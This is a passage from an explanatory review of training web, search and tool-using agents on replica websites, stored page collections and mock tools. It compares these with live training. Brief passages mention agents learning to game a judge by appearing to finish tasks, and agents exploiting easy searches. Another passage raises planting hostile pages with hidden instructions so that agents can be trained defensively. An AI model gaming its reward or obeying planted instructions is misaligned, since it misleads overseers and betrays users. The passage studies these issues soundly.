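At first, people built these copies. WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on a handful of websites that researchers can run themselves, including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. In one task, the agent must create a folder in a code repository and save a file there with the addresses of the five newest posts about space. REAL (Garg and colleagues, 2025) replicates 11 real websites, and its copies keep the changes an agent makes.

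*WebHarbor* identifies two problems with using such collections for RL. They cover few websites, and WebArena in particular is heavy to run and slow to reset. WebArena and REAL also start the agent already logged in, so it never practises logging in.

Coding agents have made replicas much cheaper. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system that needs no human builders. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working version with its own database. It then opens the result in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them. Each website takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. The collection covers 149 websites and 7,400 tasks, so all of it would cost about $540 at that rate.

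WebHarbor, released in November 2026, has a similar number of websites (153) and fewer tasks (3,518), but people check each one.

### How WebHarbor builds a copy

Nobody can copy all of Amazon, so the WebHarbor team copied only as much of each website as the tasks required. The team chose the websites used in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two of the live tests described earlier. It kept WebVoyager's tasks but wrote new ones for the other websites, because Online-Mind2Web's tasks mostly involve looking things up. Contributors listed each website's main functions, a language model turned these into possible tasks, and people revised them.

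A copy of a website needs only the pages, data and controls that its tasks use. For example, a task to buy a black kettle for under $40 requires a search page, product pages, a cart, a checkout and somewhere to store orders, but not the shop's careers page.

A coding agent then explores the real website in a browser and records its layout, page addresses and controls. It writes the copy's pages and program, and fills a small database with products, reviews and test customers with past orders. It also saves pictures from the real website or finds similar ones elsewhere. The finished copy runs without a connection to the original.

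Next, the coding agent attempts every task on the copy. When a task needs a feature the copy lacks, such as saving a delivery address, the agent adds it, resets the database and starts the task again. It repeats this until every task is possible.

A task that can be completed may still be too easy. If the only kettle in the shop is the right one, an agent can succeed by clicking the first result, and RL will teach it to do that. WebHarbor's instructions to the coding agent therefore require at least six results for a natural search and at least five near misses for each task. A near miss fails exactly one condition, such as a black kettle that costs $45 or a white one that costs $35. The coding agent must also remove headings and sort orders that give the answer away.

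Finally, reviewers compare the copy with the real website and complete each task on it. They describe any defects to the coding agent, which repairs them, and then test again. A website typically takes two or three rounds of one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for all 153 websites. Volunteers did this work, so a company would have to add reviewers' wages to the cost of the coding agents.

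The average WebHarbor copy has 37 pages, 1,320 images and 6,600 lines of code, and takes 6.7 seconds to reset. CUA-Gym, the collection of imitation applications, has only 56 image files across its 98 environments. The difference should matter to agents that work from screenshots, but WebHarbor did not test how much the images help.

About 36% of WebHarbor's tasks change stored data and 32% require a login. One task on the copy of Thumbtack, a website for hiring tradespeople, asks the agent to request quotes for an ant problem, hire the exterminator with the most reviews, mark the job as complete and leave a review. Training an agent on this task on the live website would deceive real exterminators.

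Copying websites also raises legal questions. The WebHarbor team acknowledges that other parties may hold rights to the designs, trademarks and images in its copies, which it intends for research. Chae and colleagues recommend copying only websites whose owners have given permission. A company that wanted to train a commercial agent this way might therefore have to get permission from many website owners or create its own designs.

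### Comparing the database before and after

A replica lets the developer check what the agent did instead of inferring it from screenshots. A program can save a copy of the database before the attempt and compare that copy with the database afterwards.

For the kettle task, the comparison should show one new order for one black kettle priced below $40, and one fewer kettle in stock. If the agent ordered two kettles or changed the customer's address, the comparison will show that too. WebHarbor's checking programs reject changes to unrelated data. For tasks that only involve looking something up, they check the answer and reject any change to the database. The agent has no access to the saved copy, so it can't alter it.

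Writing an exact rule to check every task takes work. Awadallah and colleagues, who built replicas for Microsoft's Fara-1.5 agents, avoid some of this work by giving a language model the list of database changes and having it decide whether the changes match the task. They report that this method makes fewer errors than their judge for live websites.

VeriEnv's checks are also automatic. For each task, a language model writes a short program that queries the replica's database, confirms that the task is possible and works out the correct answer. The resulting check always gives the same verdict on the same outcome, but when human reviewers examined 30 examples, it judged success correctly in only 76% of cases. The most common problem was that a reset filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues say that running the program again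 detects and fixes the mismatch.

Such errors can do more damage than occasional mistakes by a judging model. If the stored price of a kettle is out of date, the check rejects every correct answer. GRPO then provides no training signal unless one attempt gives the outdated price, in which case it reinforces the mistake.

### Defects that automatic construction leaves behind

In a pilot study of 26 websites, WebHarbor's reviewers found visual defects in 13, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and broken or shallow interactions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. The team says that people notice such defects easily but coding agents often overlook them.

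VeriEnv built its websites without human reviewers, and 39 of 136 failed outright. The most common causes were incomplete setup, such as a missing script to start the server, and failure to generate tasks. In the examples that people later examined, the main functions worked about 90% of the time, with search the weakest at 81%. The websites still scored 4.7 out of 5 for appearance, so a convincing look is poor evidence that a website works.

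*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) measured how much such defects matter for training. The researchers had a language model generate 500 websites from written descriptions of shops, banks, schools and other services. These were not copies of real websites, but they had similar defects, averaging 12.4 per site. The researchers searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task and found one for only 48.6% of tasks.

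They then checked and repaired the websites. Simple rules looked for broken links and invalid data. Four language-model checkers looked for problems with page structure, content, consistency between pages and the steps needed for each task. The software repaired the most serious defects first and rechecked the affected pages. This took 18 minutes per website and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. People's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%, which suggests the repairs fixed real defects. The simple rules alone had raised the feasible share to only 53.2%, because a website with no broken links can still lack a button that a task requires.

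Zhang and colleagues put individual kinds of defect back into repaired websites and trained new agents on them. Missing buttons and inaccessible forms reduced the agent's success much more than unsuitable content, such as placeholder text, which was more common but often did little harm. When the researchers left out the checker that looked for impossible tasks, the trained agent's success rate on new generated websites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

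The repairs also seem to have helped on websites from other sources. On 180 WebArena tasks, an agent trained on unrepaired websites succeeded 12.4% of the time and one trained on repaired websites 14.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The improvement was clearer on the simulated shop WebShop, where the rate rose from 29.6% to 37.2%. The full method also rewarded partial progress, which it detected using the database. An agent trained this way succeeded 18.6% of the time on WebArena and 43.8% on WebShop.

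These agents had fewer than 10 million parameters, or about one four-hundredth as many as OpenWebRL's smaller agent. A larger model might recognise a broken page and be less confused by it, but its attempts at an impossible task would still be wasted.

### Replicas compared with live websites

The WebHarbor team directly compared training on its replicas with training on live websites. For the live-trained agent, it used OpenWebRL's smaller agent, which Yang and colleagues had trained. The other agent started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same RL method, actions and judge, but trained on 123 of WebHarbor's replicas, with a similar number of tasks (2,288).

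The two agents had the following success rates. A program, not a language model, checks the results of the tests in the last two columns.

| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena | WebHarbor's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| After RL on live websites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
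| After RL on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

The agent trained on replicas did better on all four tests, including the two on live websites, where one would expect live training to work better. The agent's WebArena score rose slightly after RL on replicas but fell after live RL.

These results are encouraging for replicas, but the size of the lead on live websites is doubtful. WebHarbor quotes the live-trained agent's scores from Yang's earlier paper, so the two teams ran their tests months apart, on websites that may have changed in between. They also used different models to judge the WebVoyager results, GPT-4o for the live-trained agent and GPT-4.1 for the replica-trained one.

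The teams also handled blocked websites differently. WebHarbor left out invalid attempts, such as those that a CAPTCHA had stopped. Yang's team used a CAPTCHA-solving service, and its main score appears to count any remaining blocked tasks as failures. If websites still blocked the live-trained agent on 5% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, leaving those tasks out would raise its score from 67.0% to about 70.5%, and the lead would disappear. On WebVoyager, the lead would disappear if about 9% of tasks were blocked and left out.

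Leaving out blocked tasks also makes the test smaller. If the 38% blocking rate mentioned earlier applied here, the 70.4% is based on fewer than 190 tasks and has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

The agents' training differed in more than the websites. The live-trained agent had 140 rounds of updates, with a limit of 15 steps per attempt at first and 30 later. The replica-trained agent had 100 rounds with a limit of 50. These differences could matter a great deal, because Yang and colleagues found that using a 30-step limit throughout lowered their agent's WebVoyager score by 7.4 points, slightly more than the replica-trained agent's lead on the same test.

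All 123 training replicas were copies of websites that appear in Online-Mind2Web, so the agent may have done better on that test because it had practised on the same websites, although with different tasks. This can't explain its larger lead on WebVoyager, because the team kept copies of all 15 WebVoyager websites out of training. The agent must have learned something from the replicas that carried over to websites it had not practised on.

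The baseline is unlikely to have been set up carelessly, since Qianhui Wu co-led OpenWebRL and also led WebHarbor. But the comparison used only one training run of each kind and one size of model. Settling the question would require training several agents of each kind with the same step limits, then testing them on the same live tasks in the same week.

The safest conclusion from the two live tests is that training on replicas worked about as well as training on live websites. The replica-trained agent scored 21 points higher on WebVoyager and 23 points higher on Online-Mind2Web than it did before training, far more than these differences in testing are likely to explain.

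### Why live training did worse on WebArena

The WebArena result avoids many of these problems because WebArena runs on the researchers' own machines, where nothing blocks the agents and the websites do not change. WebHarbor reports that the difference between the two RL agents, about 19 of 226 tasks, is statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is the mix of tasks. WebArena often asks the agent to change something, such as a product's details or a code repository, while training on live sites mostly involves looking things up. WebHarbor's tasks include many changes, and its agent had its largest advantage on these, leading the live-trained agent by 21.4 points on WebArena's transactions.

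This shows that replicas let an agent practise tasks that a responsible developer can't assign on live websites. It doesn't show that a replica teaches a given task better than the live website would, though that may be less useful to know when deciding where to train.

The step limits may also have contributed. WebArena allowed 50 steps per task, but the live-trained agent had never practised with more than 30. Live RL had taught it to finish in fewer steps, which could cause it to stop before completing a long task.

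Practice with logins seems to have helped too. In a second version of the WebArena test, the agents had to log in themselves, using a username and password given in the task. The replica-trained agent scored 26.1%, compared with 21.2% for the model before RL and 16.8% for the live-trained agent.

However, the replica-trained agent improved little over its own starting point on tests scored by a program. After RL, it completed about six more tasks out of 226 on WebArena, which could be chance, and about three more out of 306 on WebHarbor's own test. When a judging agent scored the same WebHarbor attempts, the improvement looked larger, from 35.5% to 41.5%.

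The reward used in training might explain the difference. The team had programs that could check the database, but only recorded their results and used GPT-4.1's judgments as the reward, to keep the comparison with OpenWebRL fair. The agent learned to satisfy a judge that was never shown the database, so it may have become better at appearing to finish a task than at making exactly the right changes. The programs may also be too strict, since the team acknowledges that they can miss valid solutions.

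Either way, the experiment did not use the database check to decide the agent's reward, though being able to do so should be one of the main advantages of a replica. Nobody yet knows how well the same agent would have done with that reward.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already passed 95% of WebHarbor's test tasks as graded by the judging agent, and 87% as graded by the database checks. That leaves little for RL to improve, so a leading developer would need to write much harder tasks to use the same replicas.

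### From a copy to its original

Other experiments support the finding that practice on copies of websites helps on the live ones. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four websites that appear in WebVoyager: Allrecipes, Apple's website, GitHub, which hosts code, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As in Fara-1.5's live training, they trained a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to imitate the GPT-5.4 agent's successful attempts, but on the copies. They then tested the smaller model on the four live websites.

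| Live website | Without replica data | With replica data |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model improved on all four websites, even though the live versions had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, so the combined gain is about 15 tasks.

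The comparison shows that the replica data was useful, but not that it was better than other data. The model without replica data was trained to imitate only a small number of attempts on unrelated websites. The other model was trained on the same attempts plus those on replicas, so its training data was both larger and more relevant. A fairer comparison would have given the first model an equal number of extra attempts from other websites. Fara-1.5's full training data raised the combined score further, to 89.8%.

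Training with VeriEnv improved agents' performance on websites they had not practised on. Chae and colleagues had two small models attempt tasks on 97 replicas, then trained each to imitate the attempts that passed the checks. On 220 live Online-Mind2Web tasks, one model improved from 13.2% to 20.5% and the other from 11.4% to 24.6%. They also improved by 6.1 and 9.7 points on a shorter version of WebArena. Scores generally rose as the researchers added replicas, so variety seems to help, as it did in WebGym's live training.

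These gains came from replicas that nobody had corrected by hand, so a copy can be useful without being perfect. However, the final scores were low, and training agents to imitate successful attempts can hide some of a replica's defects. For example, an impossible task produces no successful attempts, so it drops out of the training data. A faulty check can still let a bad attempt into that data.

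The evidence from Weblica's invented websites, described in the previous section, suggests that a practice website need not copy a particular real one. Training on WebHarbor's more detailed copies might still transfer better, but no experiment has compared the two using the same model and tasks.

### Applications that require a login

Replicas are most valuable where training on live sites is hardest to justify. An agent can't safely learn to manage email by experimenting in somebody's real inbox. Awadallah and colleagues therefore built six replicas for Fara-1.5, covering email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

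People recorded themselves using the real applications. A coding agent used these recordings to write each copy, usually needing three to five rounds of human feedback. The researchers took particular care to make the data coherent. The email replica, for example, contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT company, with recurring colleagues, project discussions and matching calendar invitations, so an agent can practise realistic tasks that require connecting several messages.

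The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model succeeded 71.8% of the time on new tasks in the six replicas. Its predecessor, Fara-7B, which was trained only on data from the open web, succeeded 18.8% of the time. The GPT-5.4 agent that Fara-1.5 was trained to imitate succeeded 79.4% of the time.

| Replica | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5 (9B) | GPT-5.4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16.4% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Calendar | 11.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
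| Streaming | 21.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Machine-learning experiments | 11.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Accommodation | 18.0% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| Scheduling | 34.3% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Practice on the replicas probably accounts for much of this improvement, but not all of it. Fara-1.5 also started from a newer and larger model and learned from a stronger agent. Fara-7B had been trained to stop before irreversible steps such as sending a message, which would make it fail some of these tasks regardless of its ability.

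The test also used the same six replicas as training, so it shows that the model could handle new tasks in familiar applications, but not that it could manage a real inbox. The four-website experiment makes transfer to real websites plausible, although WebVoyager's tasks on those websites mostly involve finding information. Testing other kinds of tasks would require real accounts, or at least test accounts on the real services.

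Attempts on the web still made up most of Awadallah and colleagues' final training mixture, at 60.0%, compared with 12.8% for attempts on replicas. Another 12.5% covered filling in forms and interacting with users. Most of the rest trained the model to locate items on a screen and answer questions about images.

The researchers chose these proportions, including the small share of replica data, by trying different mixtures. They say they prefer a replica whenever it can support the task, because its checks are more reliable. But they had only six replicas, and they found variety more important than the number of attempts, so thousands more attempts in the same inbox would not have replaced the range of websites in the live data. This is how one developer combined a few detailed replicas with the much broader web, and it doesn't show what mixture that developer would have chosen with several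 hundred replicas.

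## Local search engines in place of live web search

A research agent answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. It needs the text of those pages but doesn't need online shops or forms to work, so a developer can store the text of millions of pages and run a private search engine over it.

The main reason to use a local search engine is the cost of live search. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on live search. They paid about $350 in search fees for only 50 updates, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

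### How the two tools work

The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of web addresses with short excerpts. The reading tool takes one of those addresses and returns the page's text or a summary. If the local versions accept the same calls and return results in the same format as the live ones, the developer can train the agent locally and then connect it to a live search service without changing anything else.

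Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, built such a system with about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. Their software converts each page's title and summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each query in the same way, then looks for pages with the closest vectors and also gives weight to matching words. Many search systems index each passage of a page separately, but Qu and colleagues used one vector per page because a passage index would have been about ten times as large and too slow for hundreds of attempts at once. The reading tool is simpler because it only looks up an address in a database.

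A local search took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for commercial services. Reading a page took 0.17 seconds locally and 7.9 seconds live. During training, the agent made 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page requests. Made one after another, these calls would have taken about nine years on live services and four and a half months locally. Qu and colleagues estimate that the calls would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on live services. They count the local cost as zero, which leaves out the cost of the servers.

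In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a third tool, which finds exact words on an open page. They tested the tools on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about obscure facts that comes with a stored collection of pages. The language model GPT-OSS-120B answered 43.9% of the questions when it could only search, 56.4% when it could also open pages, and 62.2% with all three tools.

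### Making sure the answer can be found

A stored collection is of little use if it lacks the pages that answer the training questions, so both projects chose their questions first and then gathered pages to match.

Li, Jiang and colleagues started with about 6,000 difficult questions. They searched the live web once for each, using the question and its correct answer as the query, and collected about 10,000 pages of evidence. They then added 15 million pages from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, as distractors, because without them the right page would appear near the top of almost any search. GPT-OSS-120B then attempted the questions without seeing the answers and made 5.76 million searches of the collection, nearly a thousand for each live search used to build it.

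A language model wrote LiteResearcher's questions from Wikipedia articles and BBC news reports. One question is how many stations the southeast section of Edmonton's Valley Line had when it opened in November 2023. The software deletes each question's source page from the local collection and adds related pages from the live web, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere, perhaps by counting the stations on a list. Before each stage of training, the researchers had the agent try every question eight times and dropped those it always or never got right.

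Another approach is to guess what the agent will search for. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), whose agent searches for images as well as text, used a language model to write likely queries and stored the pages they returned.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested how much the evidence pages mattered by removing them and keeping the 15 million distractors. The rate at which searches turned up an evidence page fell from 29.5% to 1.7%. GPT-OSS-120B still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, down from 56.9%, presumably from memory or from other pages. But an agent trained on these attempts scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 54.8% for the agent trained with the evidence pages. The model scored 20.8% before this training, so training without the evidence seems to have made it worse. The agent probably learned to search without success and then answer anyway. The 54.8% is also the main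 agent's score, so the two agents may have learned from different numbers of attempts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found a similar problem in a copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use to train search agents. The copy lacks many documents needed to answer the training questions, and adding them made more difference than the choice of training algorithm. Adding them made almost no difference when every training question was answerable from the original copy. This suggests that a collection doesn't need to cover the whole web, as long as it covers the training questions.

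### Results on the live web

LiteResearcher's 4-billion-parameter agent first imitated attempts by a larger research agent and then trained with RL entirely on stored pages. OpenResearcher's 30-billion-parameter agent learned only by imitation, from about 55,000 successful attempts. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that RL also works in OpenResearcher's collection. The model wrote its own questions from the stored pages and then practised answering them.

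These are the agents' scores with live search. GAIA covers general assistant tasks with several steps, and the other two tests cover facts that are hard to find.

| Agent | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher, before training | 50.5% | 55.0% | 10.6% |
| OpenResearcher, after imitation | 64.1% | 65.0% | 26.3% |
| LiteResearcher, after imitation | 55.6% | – | – |
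| LiteResearcher, after RL | 71.3% | 78.0% | 27.5% |
| SearchMaster (27B), before training | 58.3% | 74.0% | 26.5% |
| SearchMaster (27B), after RL | 75.7% | 80.0% | 41.9% |

The three teams tested their agents differently, so the useful comparison is between each agent's scores before and after training. For example, LiteResearcher's BrowseComp score comes from a sample of 400 questions and relies on summarising earlier steps when the agent's context window fills up. Without the summaries, it scored 20.3%.

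All three agents improved on the live web after practising only on stored pages. *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports an improvement on live BrowseComp for a 4-billion-parameter agent that learned to combine searches with database queries.

The agents seem to have learned how to search more than they learned particular facts. When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained one agent only on successful attempts and another only on failed ones, the two scored 54.8% and 55.1% on BrowseComp-Plus. Even a failed attempt can contain sensible queries and careful reading.

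But progress on stored pages overstates progress on the live web. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, but agents search a stored collection of pages instead of the live web. OpenResearcher's agent improved by 34.0 points on the stored version and 15.7 on the live one. SearchMaster's 9-billion-parameter agent improved by 30.1 and 7.8 points, and its 27-billion-parameter agent by 17.8 and 15.5. Part of the gap may be due to familiarity, because both teams trained their agents with the same search model they used for the BrowseComp-Plus test. The live test is also harder, since agents have to find the evidence among far more pages.

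Qu and colleagues go further and argue that local training matches or beats live training. Their agent, LiteResearcher, outscored a same-sized agent trained on the live internet, AgentCPM-Explore, on all eight of their tests, with a lead of 7.4 points on GAIA. RL raised LiteResearcher's GAIA score by 15.7 points and AgentCPM-Explore's by only 3.8. AgentCPM-Explore's developers partly blamed the unstable live environment. However, the two agents trained on different questions. In a separate experiment, adding LiteResearcher's questions to an existing set raised the GAIA score by 8.1 points, so better questions alone could explain the lead.

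### The dispute over live search in 2025

In spring 2025, two research teams took opposite positions on whether an agent needs live search to learn.

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) called training on the real web a fundamental requirement for robust research skills. They objected that researchers who use a fixed collection assume it contains the necessary information, while on the web that information may be missing, outdated or scattered. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on live search, using 50 servers to handle bursts of thousands of requests. The agent scored highest on all seven of their tests, leading agents trained with RL on Wikipedia by up to 7.2 points.

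DeepResearcher's largest lead came on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, where its agent scored 72.8% and another agent, R1-Searcher, scored 65.6%. But R1-Searcher's software restricted every search to Wikipedia, which doesn't cover all of Bamboogle's questions, so R1-Searcher would have been at a disadvantage however well it had been trained. On two tests whose answers are in Wikipedia, DeepResearcher led the best Wikipedia-trained agent by less than 2 points.

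DeepResearcher also limited how much changes on the web affected training. It excluded questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently runs Apple. It also cached search results and reused them if the agent repeated a query within a set period, such as a week.

A month later, *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a language model, which wrote five documents of about 30 words each for every query. The model's prompt contained the question and the correct answer, along with an instruction to write either "useful" or "noisy" documents. This was an early model-played environment, and developers now use language models to simulate many other tools.

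The useful documents usually contained the answer and the noisy ones did not, so the researchers could make the task gradually harder. They set the probability of noisy documents at training step i to

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities and m is the total number of steps. For their 7-billion-parameter agent, the probability rose from 0 to 0.75. It was only 0.25 halfway through, so most of the increase came late.

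Sun and colleagues then tested their agents on real Google searches. A 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 8.8% before training, 30.5% after training with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, 34.5% with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, and 32.8% with Google. A run of about 64,000 queries cost roughly $71 in computing with the largest simulator and $587 in fees with Google.

The simulator's advantage seems to come from the gradual increase in difficulty. With the proportion of noisy documents fixed at one half, the agent scored 32.6%, about the same as with Google. A simulator trained to imitate real search results also produced a better agent than one only instructed to do so, by 3 points at the largest size.

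These results show that an agent can learn to use search without real documents, at least for short factual questions. But the invented documents can be wrong. One document in a "useful" set about the 2018 Tour de France correctly placed Tom Dumoulin second but listed Geraint Thomas, the winner, as third. The simulator also provided only short excerpts, so the agent never practised opening a long page and finding the relevant part. LiteResearcher and OpenResearcher avoid both problems by storing real pages.

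### The same agent trained on local and live search

None of these results isolates the effect of live search, because the agents compared differed in other ways. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *ProMMSearchAgent* by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, and the other searched Google through a paid service. Everything else was the same, and each run went through the 6,549 training questions once.

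The locally trained agent averaged 48.8% on five tests, 1.88 percentage points less than the live-trained one. This small difference is the best direct estimate so far of how much training locally lowers an agent's score. The researchers report only one run of each kind, so some or all of the difference could be due to chance.

Tool calls took 457 seconds in the local run and 6,018 seconds in the live one. Yan and colleagues describe local training as 13 times faster, but that figure compares only tool-call time. The whole run would speed up by less, as with Weblica's faster pages.

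A second experiment compared the search results themselves. The researchers took 246 test questions for which the locally trained agent had run text searches on the live engine. They kept its queries but replaced the live results with results from the stored Wikipedia, then had the agent answer again. The agent answered 64.1% of the questions correctly with live results and 56.1% with local ones, a difference of about 20 questions.

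This second gap shows that the live engine returned more useful evidence, and that queries learned on Wikipedia worked well on Google. It is not evidence about where an agent should train, because the same agent wrote all the queries. The experiment may also exaggerate the gap, because the agent had to reuse on Wikipedia the queries it had written for Google. Otherwise, it might have tried a different query after getting poor results.

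*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) similarly found that agents trained with one local search engine also worked with other engines, and did better when given Google. An agent's score on a local engine may therefore underestimate what it can do with a better one.

Yan and colleagues credit part of the transfer to an extra reward for deciding correctly whether to search, which the agent could earn even if the stored Wikipedia lacked the answer. But their results suggest this reward was not essential for accuracy. A version trained without it averaged 52.6% on the five tests, compared with 52.8% for the full version, but searched on nearly every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

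The main comparison has other limits. The model was small, and its developers later trained the full version for twice as long, so any difference might grow or shrink with more training. The comparison also covers only text search. Image search used stored results in both runs and in testing because live image search was slow and expensive.

Another comparison, in *SearchGym* (2026), gave mixed results. It tested two versions of an agent called ASearcher, one trained on local search and one on the web, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The web-trained version scored higher on GAIA (38.8% to 26.2%), while the locally trained version scored higher on xbench-DeepSearch (43% to 32%). Each test has only about 100 questions, so the differences amount to 13 and 11 questions. SearchGym's own agent, which also trained locally, scored higher than both versions on both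 tests. How a team builds its local environment and training questions may therefore matter at least as much as whether the search is live.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

Like a copied website, a stored collection goes out of date. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), for example, describes an agent that trained on a web snapshot from 2022. Such an agent gets little practice at noticing when a newer page has made an older one outdated. Live search would only partly solve this problem, because the reward check compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Someone would still have to keep the stored answers current for questions such as who Apple's chief executive is.

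Stored pages can contradict one another, so an agent can practise comparing sources. Some of LiteResearcher's questions require this, including one in which the agent has to check several sources to find out whether a milk powder for students contains sucrose. But the collections are probably cleaner than the web, because FineWeb's creators filtered out much low-quality text and the pages that LiteResearcher gathered had already ranked well in a search engine. The local tools are also more dependable than live websites, some of which failed to respond to DeepResearcher's agent or returned irrelevant text to block automated visitors.

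Some web pages are hostile, such as those with hidden instructions for an agent to abandon its task. A developer could plant such pages in a stored collection, where an agent's mistake would harm nobody. Yoon and colleagues plant invented documents for a different purpose, including some that fit all but one of a question's clues. But a developer would have to update the planted pages to keep up with people who write spam or attacks, who adapt to whatever works.

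Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a local collection may not capture the diversity and volatility of the open web. None of the experiments above measures how much this limitation reduces an agent's performance on fresh, misleading or hostile pages. ProMMSearchAgent's 1.88-point gap is an average over ordinary questions, so the loss on such pages could be larger.

The closest evidence comes from SEAL-0, a live test of 111 questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. Training on stored pages improved the score of SearchMaster's smaller agent from 26.1% to 35.1% and that of its larger one from 30.6% to 38.3%. LiteResearcher scored 41.8%, only 1.3 points more than the live-trained AgentCPM-Explore, although it led by 7.4 points on GAIA and 8.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. The gap may be narrower on SEAL-0 because live training helped AgentCPM-Explore handle conflicting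 sources. But this is weak evidence, because 1.3 points is only one or two questions and LiteResearcher's lead was even smaller on another test.

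## Mock tools and language models that play the environment

A search engine only returns information, but many tools that agents use also make changes, such as cancelling orders, issuing refunds or moving meetings. A mock version of such a tool has to accept each change and reflect it in every later reply.

Developers build these stand-ins in two ways. In a code-backed environment, a program and a database answer the agent's calls. In a model-played environment, a language model writes the replies based on the tool's description and the history of the attempt. Writing code for every tool takes more work. A language model can imitate almost any tool with a description, but it can lose track of what the agent has changed.

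### Cancelling an order

Suppose a customer wants to cancel order 1042, for a kettle, and then check which orders are still open. The agent first calls `cancel_order("1042")`.

In a code-backed environment, a program finds order 1042 in the database and checks that it hasn't shipped. The program marks the order as cancelled, records a refund, returns the kettle to stock and sends a confirmation. When the agent then calls `list_orders("open")`, the program reads the same database, so order 1042 no longer appears. If the agent had mistyped the number as 1024, it would have received an error.

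In a model-played environment, the simulating model receives only text. It reads the description of `cancel_order` and the agent's call to cancel order 1042, then writes that the order is cancelled and that $38 is being refunded to the customer. There is no database to update, so when the agent requests the open orders, the model must infer the answer from the history. It may correctly leave out order 1042, or it may list the order as awaiting shipment or add a toaster that contradicts an earlier reply. If the agent had tried to cancel order 1024, which doesn't exist, the model might well have invented the order and reported it cancelled.

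*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model inventing data. An agent asked a simulated airline system for a customer's details. The model playing the airline system had no customer record, so it took what it could from the reservation and made up plausible data for the rest, such as a home address.

When a language model plays the environment, the details it invents do little harm if its later replies agree with them. Contradictions are worse, because the agent can be penalized for them. For example, an agent might cancel order 1042, check the order list, find the order still there, and cancel it again. A judge might count the repeated call as a mistake, and RL would then make the agent less likely to check its work.

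### Environments backed by code

Corecraft, from the company Surge AI, is a detailed example of the code-backed design. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties and promotions. The agent has 23 tools for tasks such as searching for orders, processing returns and checking whether parts are compatible. Each attempt runs in its own container, so a return the agent processes shows up in its later searches but not in other attempts.

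The shop also has some of the flaws of a real company's systems, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. Its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. It received exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list.

Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each one. A judging model checks the agent's final response against every criterion, such as whether it points out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria that the response meets. The database answers the agent's calls but doesn't directly determine the reward, so an unwanted change to the database could go unpenalized if the response doesn't mention it.

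Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 of these tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on 150 new Corecraft tasks and several outside benchmarks. Among the outside benchmarks, BFCL tests whether a model writes tool calls correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications.

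| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
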